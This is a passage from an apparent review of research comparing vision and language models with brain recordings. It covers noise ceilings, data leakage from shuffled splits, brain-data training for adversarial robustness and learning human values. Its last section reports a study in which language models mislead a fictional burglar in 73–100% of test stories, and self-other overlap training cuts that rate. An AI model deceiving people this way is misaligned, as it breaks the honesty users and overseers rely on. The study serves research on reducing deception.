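where θ is the angle between one person's mixture and the average mixture. If the true ceiling is 0.5 and cos θ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.4. Researchers normally fit a model's weights separately for each person, so the model can reproduce that person's own mixture. A model that scores 0.45 would then appear to beat the ceiling by 12.5%, when it has really reached 90% of what is possible.

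Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range whenever the estimated ceiling can be too low but not too high. The bottom of the range is the raw score, and the top is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, with a maximum of 1. For this model the range would run from 0.45 to 1, which doesn't overstate what is known but isn't very informative. Repeated recordings of one person under the same conditions largely avoid the problem. RSA does too, because it makes one prediction for everybody.

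Brain-to-brain comparisons can set too low a standard for a similar reason. Brain recordings are noisy, while a model's activity usually isn't, so a model may predict someone's brain activity better than another person's recording does only because the model's activity is cleaner. Feather and colleagues ask researchers to correct for noise, but the correction relies on estimates of how reliable the recordings are.

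### Models that reach the brain's level and still differ

The largest recent test of the brain-to-brain standard used fMRI recordings of 10 people who watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with 19 regions of the visual cortex. On linear predictivity, the best models matched or beat the average score between two people in almost every region. These models were trained in quite different ways. V-JEPA 2, a family of models that learn by predicting missing parts of videos, scored highest overall, but models that learned to match pictures with captions also did well, as did one that learned the three-dimensional layout of scenes.

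This doesn't mean the models explained most of the brain's activity. One V-JEPA 2 model predicted only 17% of the variation in V1. On RSA, the family's highest-scoring model reached 30% to 86% of the brain-to-brain level, depending on the region. A model could therefore pass the NeuroAI Turing Test on one measure and fail it on another, with the same people and videos.

Höfling and colleagues then added the requirement that a model layer that works like V1 should have V1's alignment pattern, not just a high score against V1. A region's alignment pattern is the list of its similarity scores against all 19 regions. For example, activity in one person's V1 resembles other people's V1 most closely, nearby areas somewhat less, and distant areas least. These patterns were very consistent from person to person. In six regions, they also resembled the brain's physical wiring, as shown in scans of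 1,065 other people, more than chance would predict.

Invented scores for three regions show what this adds:

| | V1 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |
| Layer of model A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Layer of model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.57 |

The two models have the same similarity score for V1, but model B's layer resembles every region about equally. This suggests that the layer contains a broad mixture of visual features that happens to include those of V1.

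In the real data, every model matched people's patterns less well than those patterns matched one another. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had led the ordinary ranking, did badly in most regions. Höfling and colleagues argue that such a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without explaining well how the brain works. That distinction seems right. The new requirement rules out models that the old scores could not, but nobody has yet shown that it rules out the right ones. Showing that would take a recovery test like Avitan and Golan's, in which a known network supplies the patterns.

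#### Equal scores from different parts of the activity

Two models can also get the same score in the same region by predicting different parts of its activity. Suppose a region's activity varies equally along three independent directions. A model that captures the first and second predicts two thirds of the variation, and so does a model that captures the second and third.

To detect this, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. They split each person's repeated recordings into halves and found the directions of activity that one half could reliably predict in the other. For each of these directions u, they calculated how much of it a model's predictions covered:

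coverage = ‖Qᵀu‖²

Here u is a unit vector, and the columns of Q are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the model's predicted responses. Coverage is 1 if u lies within that span and 0 if u is perpendicular to it.

The standard was again other people's brain activity, which on average covered 0.959 of the most reliable direction and 0.868 of the top ten, with more reliable directions weighted more heavily. The first three directions carried 88.6% of the total weight, so a model can get most of the possible score by capturing very few directions.

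The most informative comparison was between trained networks and networks of the same design with random weights. A random network hasn't learned to recognise anything, so it serves as a known wrong answer for any function that depends on learning. In some cases the random network predicted the brain about as accurately as the trained one, so the usual score could not distinguish them. Nakamura and colleagues could still tell them apart because the two covered different directions.

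### Auditing a consciousness test

Calibration matters most when researchers apply a test that works on brains to a different kind of system. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) proposes a way to calibrate tests of consciousness applied to language models. "Consciousness" here means access, or whether information becomes available to the whole system for report and use, rather than felt experience.

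The example comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information enters awareness all at once or not at all. The theory predicts that a barely audible sound, played many times, will produce two groups of brain responses, strong and weak, instead of a smooth range. In the original experiment, 20 people listened to a vowel in noise at six levels of loudness. The researchers reduced each brain recording to one number and tested whether a two-state or a graded statistical model fit the numbers better. In the version for language models, the number of clues about an unnamed concept replaces loudness, and a reading of the model's activity at one layer replaces the brain recording.

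The graded statistical model assumes that every item has the same threshold. This can fail after this move, because some concepts may need more clues than others. If half the concepts produce a strong response after about two clues and the rest after about six, then with four clues, half of the responses will be strong and half weak. The data will look as if they have two states, although the response to each concept rises smoothly.

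The audit has three parts. The researcher scores each statistical model by how much probability it gives to responses that were not used to fit it. Only the difference between two models' scores counts, and this difference stays the same whatever units the recordings are in. The researcher also writes down five choices that people tend to carry over from the brain study without thinking:

- which statistical models compete
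- how to fit them
- what counts as one independent sample
- what the uncertainty interval describes
- what result leads to which decision

The third choice changes in this example. The brain study sampled people, but a language model with fixed weights is a single system that responds the same way each time it gets the same input, so the independent samples have to be concepts.

Finally, the researcher runs the whole test on simulated data with a known answer. When van Rooyen used the original statistical models unchanged, they wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 graded datasets, or 8%. In the setting where thresholds varied most, they made this mistake in 651 of 1,000 datasets. A version adapted to language models made no such mistakes in the same 12,000 datasets and found two states in 599 of the 600 datasets that had them. But those 600 were all easy cases, and the adapted test's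 uncertainty interval was too narrow in six of the 12 graded settings. Van Rooyen therefore says the test isn't ready to support a firm conclusion, and has not yet reported results from a real language model.

A low error rate would show only that the test can detect a two-state response. Simulated numbers can't show whether such a response in a language model is related to access.

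## Language models compared with the human brain

Most comparisons of language models with brains are about how people understand what they read and hear, not about consciousness. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, usually to predict the next word. Researchers record the brain activity of people reading or listening, give a model the same text, and try to predict the recordings from the model's activity.

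The model splits the text into words and parts of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each one. An fMRI scan is much slower and may cover a whole sentence, so researchers have to reduce many lists to one by keeping only the last word's list or by averaging or adding them all. They then measure linear predictivity as they would for a vision model.

### The claim that brains predict the next word

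In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of human brain recordings, all from areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. GPT2-XL, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, matched the recordings best overall.

| What people did | Recording | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL's score as a share of the ceiling |
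|---|---|---|---|
| Read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI, 10 people | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Read separate sentences, one word at a time | Electrodes on the brain, 5 people | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Listened to stories | fMRI, 5 people | 0.20 | 32% |

These ceilings are low, so even a model with a perfect score on the passages has a correlation of only about 0.32 with the recordings and explains about 10% of their variation.

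Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit the brain data better (r = 0.44, averaged over the three datasets), while skill at other language tasks showed no such link. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system works by prediction. Networks with random weights also scored well above chance, which suggested that their design was itself somewhat brain-like. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* added evidence from the timing of brain signals, some of which carry information about the next word hundreds of milliseconds before the listener hears it.

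The link between next-word prediction and fit to brain activity has another possible explanation. To predict words well, a model has to keep track of grammar, topic and what each pronoun refers to. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that language models fit the brain because they have learned so many generally useful features of language. The brain could use the same features without predicting anything.

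### How neighbouring sentences leak information

Held-out data are a fair test only if the data used for fitting don't contain the same information. This is easy to get wrong with brain recordings, because activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, often for reasons unrelated to the text.

Suppose a voxel responds with 5, 6, 6 and 5 to the four sentences of one passage and with 1, 2, 2 and 1 to the four sentences of another. The responses to the first passage are higher only because the volunteer was more alert. A researcher holds out the third sentence of each passage. A model whose only information is which passage each sentence belongs to can predict each missing response by averaging the other three from that passage. This gives 5.33 and 1.33, close to the true responses of 6 and 2. Guessing the average of all six training responses each time would give a squared error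 ten times as large, so the model's R² is 0.9, although it contains no information about language. If the researcher holds out a whole passage instead, the model has no data about that passage and can do no better than guess the average of the training responses.

Researchers call the first method a shuffled split and the second a contiguous split. Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits. GPT2-XL's activity can reveal which passage a sentence comes from, because the model receives the earlier sentences along with each new one and because sentences in a passage share a topic.

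In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered by building a baseline that does not use the words. It gives each passage its own set of patterns and makes the patterns of neighbouring sentences similar. With shuffled splits, this baseline predicted the passage recordings better than GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage experiments, and 63% in the other. With contiguous splits, it scores zero by design.

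GPT2-XL's early and late layers looked most like the brain with shuffled splits, but its middle layers did with contiguous splits. Layer scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

Some of the brain activity that the baseline predicts may still be a real response to language, since sentences in the same passage also resemble each other in meaning. Shuffled splits can't separate that response from a drift in alertness.

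Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, then rechecked the link with next-word prediction, using 36 of the original models. With contiguous splits, the link was significant across all 36 models but disappeared when they excluded two static word models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The pooled correlation came from the gap between the static models and the rest, as in Schultzberg's example of two groups of product changes.

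The apparent advantage of left-to-right models, such as GPT-2, over models that read in both directions also depended on the method. On the passage recordings, 51% of comparisons significantly favoured left-to-right models when the researchers kept only the last word's list, but fewer than 10% did when they averaged or added the lists.

### Sentence length, position and word meanings

With the leak closed, GPT2-XL still predicted 3.2% and 3.7% of the variation in the two passage experiments. Feghhi and colleagues asked how much of this simpler features could also predict. They calculated

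share accounted for = 1 − [R²(simple features and GPT2-XL) − R²(simple features)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

For example, if GPT2-XL alone predicts 4% of the variation, the simple features alone predict 3%, and the two together predict 4%, then the simple features account for 75% of what GPT2-XL predicts. Each row of the table adds a feature to those above it.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
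|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Sense of each word (a computer mouse or an animal) | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence length and position accounted for essentially all of the brain activity that the untrained GPT2-XL explained. Even with random weights, the network adds a distinct pattern for each position in the text, so sentences in the same position get similar activity. Its units also have a positive average output, so summing their activity across words gives a larger total for a longer sentence. These properties are enough to explain the scores that had made the design look brain-like.

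A control feature can also hide a real effect. In the recordings of separate sentences, word position accounted for about 80% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. But activity at many of those electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the sentence's meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that position may therefore reflect language processing as well as something trivial.

The three datasets are also small and unusual. Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on such comparisons, agrees in *Open reviews* (2025) that the criticism is correct but warns against extending it to the whole field. Two larger studies found that models that are better at predicting the next word also fit the brain better. One used fMRI recordings from 100 people and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, from 95. The other had each person listen to five hours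 of stories. Hadidi and colleagues accept Nastase's warning. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its data, and they describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

### Brain fit and performance in 630 models

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the largest recent study to support a link between a model's performance and its similarity to the brain. It used a form of CKA to compare 36 language models and 594 vision models with fMRI recordings from four people. Language models that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests matched the brain more closely (r = 0.89). Among vision models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the brain was 0.53.

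The four people looked at photographs, while each language model received a written caption of each photograph. A match could therefore arise because the caption describes what the photograph shows, such as a dog on a beach, even if the model and the brain process sentences differently. The conference version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges that the language results reflect "visual-semantic alignment".

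The 0.89 also comes from 36 models that range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and belong to a few families, so they are far from independent tests. Two comparisons within families come closer to the trial-level evidence that medicine requires. A further-trained version of a Llama model had higher brain fit and better performance than the original, and a further-trained Gemma model was lower on both. Both results are in the expected direction, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

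The vision result can be reconciled with Linsley and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks fitted monkey IT cortex less well. The studies used different species, brain areas and scores, and a positive correlation across hundreds of networks of all qualities can coexist with a decline among the very best.

#### Brain fit comes first in training

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the Pythia family of language models, brain fit began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%. By then, scores on two language tests had reached only half their maximum. In the vision models they followed, brain fit reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of training, while accuracy climbed more gradually.

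The 2025 version suggested that brain-like activity may be "a necessary stepping stone" to greater ability. The conference version reports Granger tests, which ask whether the past of one quantity helps to predict another. In its simplest form, the test fits

performance now = a × past performance + b × past brain fit + error

and checks whether b differs from zero. The researcher then swaps the two quantities and repeats the test. Past brain fit predicted later performance more reliably than the reverse, and the conference version calls brain-like activity an "early-emerging correlate of learning".

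That weaker wording is right, because a falling barometer predicts a storm better than a storm predicts a falling barometer, but it doesn't cause the storm. Something similar could happen in training if models first learn common words and topics, which may be enough to match brain responses to photographs, and only later learn what the tests require. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks tend to learn easy features early and that those features can dominate a similarity score. Brain fit would then rise early and level off while the model continued to improve, as happened in the Pythia models.

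The order may also depend on how researchers measure performance. Suppose a test question takes three steps, and the model's chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Halfway through, its chance of answering the whole question correctly is only 0.5³, or 0.125. A measure that rose steadily with the skill would seem to improve first, even though both measures track the same skill.

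To test whether brain-like activity is necessary for language tasks, researchers have to prevent it and see whether the model performs worse. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models became worse at language tasks after being trained to be poor predictors of brain activity. However, the training could also have removed useful language features that brains happen to share.

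### A test that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard, with four levels of evidence:

| Level | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict held-out recordings better than simple features and every control |
| Relations | Match the various brain sites in the same pattern as a real brain site does |
| Mechanism | Predict worse after losing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, mainly where that information should matter |
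| Reliability | Reach a set fraction of the agreement between brain recordings |

Some controls were random numbers that had as many dimensions as the model's activity, or that changed as slowly over time. For others, Jia took the model's own activity and shifted it in time, shuffled the word order or swapped the layer labels. If time-shifted activity predicts the brain as well as the original, the prediction doesn't depend on which words the person was hearing at each moment.

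To pass overall, a comparison had to succeed at all four levels, beat the controls and hold up across recordings. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed even the first level. Before Jia applied the other controls, 196 of 414 prediction results were better than the simple features, so a more lenient analysis would have given a different impression.

The result is weaker evidence against language models than "none of 146" suggests. Jia used data that had already been processed and tested six models with fewer than two billion weights each. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 came from one MEG dataset, and some estimates rest on one independent recording unit. The models also predicted the recordings poorly, with only 35 of the 414 prediction results showing a positive correlation. Other studies have obtained clearly positive scores, so the low scores here may be due to these data or the way Jia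 processed them.

Requiring success on every test also makes it easy to miss a true match. If a model that really worked like the brain had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the six conditions, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. Every comparison here had already failed at prediction, so this problem doesn't explain why none met all six, but it would make a failure by a better model hard to interpret.

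Jia tested the method on a strong artificial signal, which passed all four levels. When Jia replaced the model with one brain recording and compared it with another, the recording passed the relations and reliability levels in one dataset but failed in a second. Jia did not put real brain recordings through the prediction and mechanism levels, so nobody knows how often a true match would pass the whole test. A model's failure is therefore only weak evidence against a match.

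### Words, sentences and motives

The best-supported conclusion is that language models and brains share information about words. In the passage recordings, adding a fixed list of numbers for each word raised the share accounted for in the first experiment from 39% to 81%, so the match reflects much more than sentence length and position. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also found that models predict activity across a wide network of brain areas in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French.

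Shared language processing is a stronger claim, because it means that the model and the brain combine words in similar ways. Fixed lists of numbers for individual words don't combine them. Adding up the lists for "the dog chased the cat" gives the same total as for "the cat chased the dog", although the sentences mean different things. If these lists can produce part of a brain score, that part is therefore not evidence of shared processing.

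In the passage experiments, that leaves at most about 19% and 10% of what GPT2-XL explained. Hadidi and colleagues found that adding GPT2-XL to position, word rate and fixed word lists significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that context may well contribute more in recordings of long, engaging stories. But the study of three languages, which did use stories, found that neither how surprising each word was nor the number of dimensions in a layer's activity explained which layers fit best. It concluded that the match is robust but is weaker evidence of shared computation than researchers had assumed. A later section describes a stricter test of the match, which uses sentences designed to drive or suppress the brain's language areas.

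The volunteers in these studies read, listened or looked at pictures. None of the studies measured values or motives, such as what the volunteers wanted or whether they would tell the truth. The review *Linguistics and human brain* notes that the field relies largely on such passive tasks and has done little work on conversation or on what speakers intend. Shen and colleagues found that language models matched limbic regions, which are often associated with emotion, especially well. This does not indicate shared feelings, because the match came from captions and photographs, and the same regions are involved in memory and meaning.

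Suppose a house guest and a burglar both read a note that says "the key is under the mat". They understand it equally well, and recordings from their language areas might be almost the same. A language model's internal activity could closely match both recordings, but we couldn't tell from the match what the model would do with the key.

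## Models trained to have human-like activity

Researchers can test more directly whether resembling a brain changes a model's behavior by training a model to resemble a brain or a person and then checking whether it gains the function. Comparing finished models with brains can't show this. As in CAST, researchers change the marker and then look at the outcome. They have to measure the outcome separately because a marker can become less reliable once a model is trained on it (Goodhart's law). They also need a fair comparison, because almost any extra training can change what a model does.

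### Vision networks trained on monkey brains

The best-known experiment of this kind tried to make networks harder to fool with adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause a mistake. In 2023, Joel Dapello, James DiCarlo and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects while also making one of its late layers respond like a monkey's IT cortex. In such experiments, training usually minimises a sum of the form

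loss = error on the recognition task + α × mismatch with the brain data

where α sets how much the match counts. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long review, lists the ingredients in this case. The brain data came from 188 IT cells and 2,880 images, the network was a CORnet-S, and CKA measured the match.

MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* reports that the trained layer also became a better match for the neural activity of a monkey whose recordings were not used in training, even on new images. The network had therefore learned something about IT in general. It also behaved more like people than a similar-sized network trained without brain data did, tending to succeed on images that people got right and fail on those they got wrong.

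The network was also harder to fool. The review gives these gains in accuracy over the ordinary network:

| Test images | Limit on the attack | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.001 for each pixel | 20.9% |
| Same kind as in training | 0.25 for the whole image | 13.3% |
| Photographs of a different kind | 0.002 for each pixel | 11.1% |
| Photographs of a different kind | 0.2 for the whole image | 9.6% |

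The gains on the unfamiliar photographs matter more, because they show that the benefit extends beyond the kind of image used in training. But the attacks were very weak. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness step in an ordinary image file. Stronger attacks still fooled the network, although DiCarlo points out that strong enough attacks fool people too.

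#### Shuffled and artificial brain data

If a network trained with brain data does better than one trained without it, the brain data may not be the reason. Any second training target might help, for example by stopping the network from relying too heavily on quirks of its training images. To rule this out, researchers can repeat the training with a target unrelated to how a brain responds to each image.

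Li, Brendel and colleagues (*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, 2019) ran this kind of control with mice. They showed the mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 V1 cells at a time. Most photographs appeared only once, so the recordings were noisy. To reduce the noise, they trained a small network to predict the cells' responses and used its predictions to calculate how similar the responses to each pair of photographs were. They then trained image classifiers to reproduce those similarities.

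This training raised accuracy on the noisiest test pictures from about 20% to about 50%. Shuffling the table of similarities, so that pairs of photographs received the wrong targets, gave a much smaller benefit, as did using a table from another image-recognition network. The mouse's responses to particular images therefore seemed to matter. The raw recordings did not give the same boost, so cleaning them mattered too.

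Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found a much simpler explanation. The mouse similarities correlated at 0.83 with how similar the photographs were pixel by pixel. Attias and colleagues replaced the mouse data with a target calculated from the pixels alone:

- 1 if the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8
- −1 if it is below −0.8
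- 0 otherwise

Under this training target, two photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.9 should produce nearly the same activity, and two with a similarity of 0.5 should produce unrelated activity. A slightly changed photograph still has a very high pixel similarity to the original, so the target trains the network to ignore small changes. Most of the effect was in the earliest layer, and the trained networks relied more on the coarse features of an image than on fine detail.

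Networks trained on this target resisted random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as networks trained on mouse data, so the benefit doesn't depend on using brain data. Neither target protected against a third kind of attack, SimBA, which suggests that the two work in much the same way. Shuffling had shown that the content of the target mattered. It couldn't show that this content was specific to brains, because pixel similarity was a confound in the target and shuffling destroyed it along with everything else.

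Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, trained a small network to sort photographs into 100 categories while matching recordings from monkey V1. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. When they shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of 52.3%, so more than 90% of the gain did not depend on how the monkeys responded to particular images. Training the network to match random numbers worked almost as well. But the network trained on the real recordings resisted moderate adversarial attacks better than the one trained on shuffled recordings. Pirlot and colleagues did not try a pixel-based target, so the extra robustness could have the same explanation as the mouse result.

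Brain data helped a larger network less. With the best settings, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 68.14% to 68.61%, and giving it too much weight made the network less accurate.

#### A test with a robust teacher

Training a network to copy another system's activity can transfer that system's robustness. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes simulations in which the teacher was a network already robust to adversarial attacks, used in place of a brain. A student network learned either from the teacher's labels alone or from both the labels and the teacher's internal similarities. In both cases the student trained only on ordinary images. With the smallest training set, its accuracy under attack was 45% with labels alone and 62% with both.

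This is good evidence because the researchers knew that the teacher was robust and could record its activity without noise. In a version with colour photographs, adding noise to the recorded activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. Li and colleagues similarly found that raw mouse recordings helped much less than cleaned ones. In *How to optimize neuroscience data utilization and experiment design*, Tuckute, Finzi and colleagues (2024) warn that the results of training on brain data depend heavily on the amount and variety of data. They still think the method is worth considering, because it may pick up mechanisms that no experimenter would have thought to build into a model.

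Adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training set, was more effective in the same simulation, reaching 68%. Copying the teacher's activity as well added at most one percentage point. The review criticizes most studies of brain data for comparing their networks only with ordinary, fragile ones. An engineer who wants a robust network needs to know whether brain data improve on the best existing defence.

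#### Robust networks that are no more brain-like

It is less clear that training a model to match monkey brain activity works as well as training it to match a robust network. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) compares such representations with biological activity, using measurements of how sensitive individual sites in monkey IT are to small changes in an image. If single sites are no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network, training a model to copy them may not add much. A monkey could still see reliably, because its behaviour depends on many cells together.

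Other researchers have asked the reverse question, whether robust networks are more like brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine adversarially trained networks with monkey V4 and IT. The trained networks were no more similar to the monkey's brain than ordinary networks were, although they had become much less similar to those ordinary networks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and resemblance to people or brains. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a similar point about behaviour.

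These findings mean that we can't infer that a network is robust from its brain-like activity, or the reverse. They are consistent with the experiment by Dapello and colleagues, because training on brain data could make a network more robust even if most networks that are robust became so by other means.

Resemblance to earlier brain areas may matter more for behaviour. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that several studies have linked a V1-like early stage to more human-like behaviour, but that nobody knows whether the link extends to deeper areas. The researchers trained classifiers on the stages of a model built to resemble successive brain areas. The classifier that used the V2-like stage performed best on unfamiliar kinds of image and agreed most with people.

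### Learning human values from human-like similarities

Recognising objects is a long way from knowing what people care about. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a program learns human values faster and more safely if it groups actions as people do. Their first experiments were simulations. They gave each of 100 imaginary actions a moral score from −3 to 3, and gave the learning program a table of how similar the actions were:

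similarity = 6 − |score of one action − score of the other|

At each step the program chose one of ten available actions and received a reward close to that action's moral score. It used the similarities to guess the value of actions it had not tried.

Suppose the program knows that saving a life scores 3 and stealing a wallet scores −2. It has to guess the value of walking a neighbour's dog, whose true score is 1. The similarities are 4 to saving a life and 3 to stealing a wallet. One simple method takes an average weighted by similarity:

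(4 × 3 + 3 × −2) / 7 = 0.86

That is close to the truth. Now suppose the table mistakenly treats dog-walking as an action that scores −3. Its similarity to saving a life falls to 0 and its similarity to stealing a wallet rises to 5, so the guess becomes −2. The program will then avoid a kind act until experience corrects the guess. The same sort of error can also lead it to try a harmful act.

Wynn and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors by replacing up to 80 of the 100 scores with random ones before calculating the table. They measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between the altered table and the correct one. In 4,500 runs for each of two kinds of learning program, better-aligned programs earned more reward, took fewer immoral actions and found the best actions sooner.

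Varying the alignment directly is a strong design, but the result here was almost guaranteed because the researchers had calculated the similarities from the moral scores. An accurate table therefore already showed which actions were morally alike, so a program that had one only needed to learn which end of the scale was good.

#### Similarity judgements from people

Later experiments in the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 addressed this problem. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people how moral each action was. Separately, they asked people how similar the actions were. They took similarity tables from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers, and similarity ratings from several GPT models. A model counted as aligned if its table agreed with people's similarity judgements.

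The learning program used each table in turn. It practised on 25 of the actions for up to 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. Tables that agreed better with people led to higher moral scores and fewer immoral choices in both phases. The similarities between practised and new actions mattered more than those among the practised actions, which makes sense because the program had to use them to generalise.

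Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with people's ratings of the same actions on ten different scales. The benefit appeared for most scales, with the exception of difficulty, where better alignment did not significantly improve choices among new actions. They suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends on who does it. As a control, they rewarded the program for choosing actions with longer descriptions. Human-like similarities did not work best for that task, so they don't simply make every task easier to learn.

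This is better evidence than the simulation, because nobody had built the moral scores into the tables. But it is still a correlation across a few existing models, which differ in many other ways. A model trained on more text might match people's similarity judgements more closely and also contain more information about morality. The actions all concerned justice, and the judgements came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

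#### From "necessary" to "can support"

The first version called representational alignment necessary but not sufficient for value alignment. Later versions say that it can support learning human values. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. In the original simulation, each run continued until the program repeatedly chose the best action, so even badly aligned programs learned the values. They took longer and did more harm along the way, which matters a great deal if a program is learning in the real world.

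The result suggests that human-like similarities could help a large language model apply what it has learned about people's values to unfamiliar cases. Wynn and colleagues expect poor alignment to matter even more in complex settings. That is plausible but untested, because the programs in these experiments had to use the table they received, whereas a large model can reorganise its own activity during training. With enough examples, it might learn the right values from similarities nothing like a person's.

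Like the comparisons of language models with brains, the experiments don't test motive. The program received a reward for acting morally, so it always had an incentive to use what it learned that way. Human-like similarities could just as well help a model that aims only to appear moral.

Cheung (2026) argues in *Beneficial Misalignment* that forcing an AI system to process information as people do could limit it to human ability. His example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. A human player would almost never have chosen the move, and it helped AlphaGo win. The essay is about capability rather than values, and Cheung accepts that researchers who want to understand the brain are right to aim for resemblance.

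### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

A more direct attempt to give models a function relevant to alignment starts from research on empathy. When people see someone else in pain, some of their brain activity resembles what happens when they are in pain themselves. Studies have found more of this overlap in people who perform extreme acts of altruism, and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) asked whether increasing a similar overlap in language models would make them more honest. The human evidence is a correlation, like the link between extra heartbeats and death across patients, so it can't show what will happen when someone changes the overlap.

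#### The loss and the burglar scenario

For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they describe. In one, the model is planning to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob is planning to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded its activity in one layer. The loss is the mean squared difference,

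loss = (1/n) Σ (a_self − a_other)²

where n is the number of values recorded and a_self and a_other are the matching values for the two prompts. Training adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce this loss. The loss doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the training prompts do not reveal which room holds the object.

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. The prompt tells the model that it wants to steal the expensive object and keep it from others. Bob wants the same object and asks where it is. If the model recommends the room with the cheap object, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

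They trained five copies of each model and tested every copy on 250 versions of the story, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers:

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

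These are large changes, and the models lost little general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational skill scored out of 10, Mistral's score stayed about the same, Gemma's fell from 8.81 to 8.40, and CalmeRys's fell from 8.96 to 8.5. The starting rate seems to depend on details of the set-up. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral.

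#### How far the change generalised

Carauleanu and colleagues then wrote seven variations of the story, changing Bob's name, the wording of the goal, the wording of the question, or some combination of these. They also wrote two new stories, one about a treasure hunt and one about finding a key to escape from a room.

| Deceptive answers, before → after (%) | Mistral | Gemma | CalmeRys |
|---|---|---|---|
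| Average of the seven variations | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |

The two larger models did well throughout, but Mistral's improvement hardly carried over to the treasure hunt. A result on the original story alone would therefore have overstated how honest Mistral had become. Even the new stories keep much of the original structure, with a valuable object in one of two places and another character who wants to know where it is.

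#### An honest model or an answer pattern

Critics worry that the models have learned an answer pattern instead of honesty. The training makes a model's activity on the prompt about Bob resemble its activity on the prompt about itself. A model that wanted the expensive object and had to suggest a room to itself would name the room containing that object. If it answered the prompt about Bob in the same way, it would name the same room, and the researchers would count its answer as honest.

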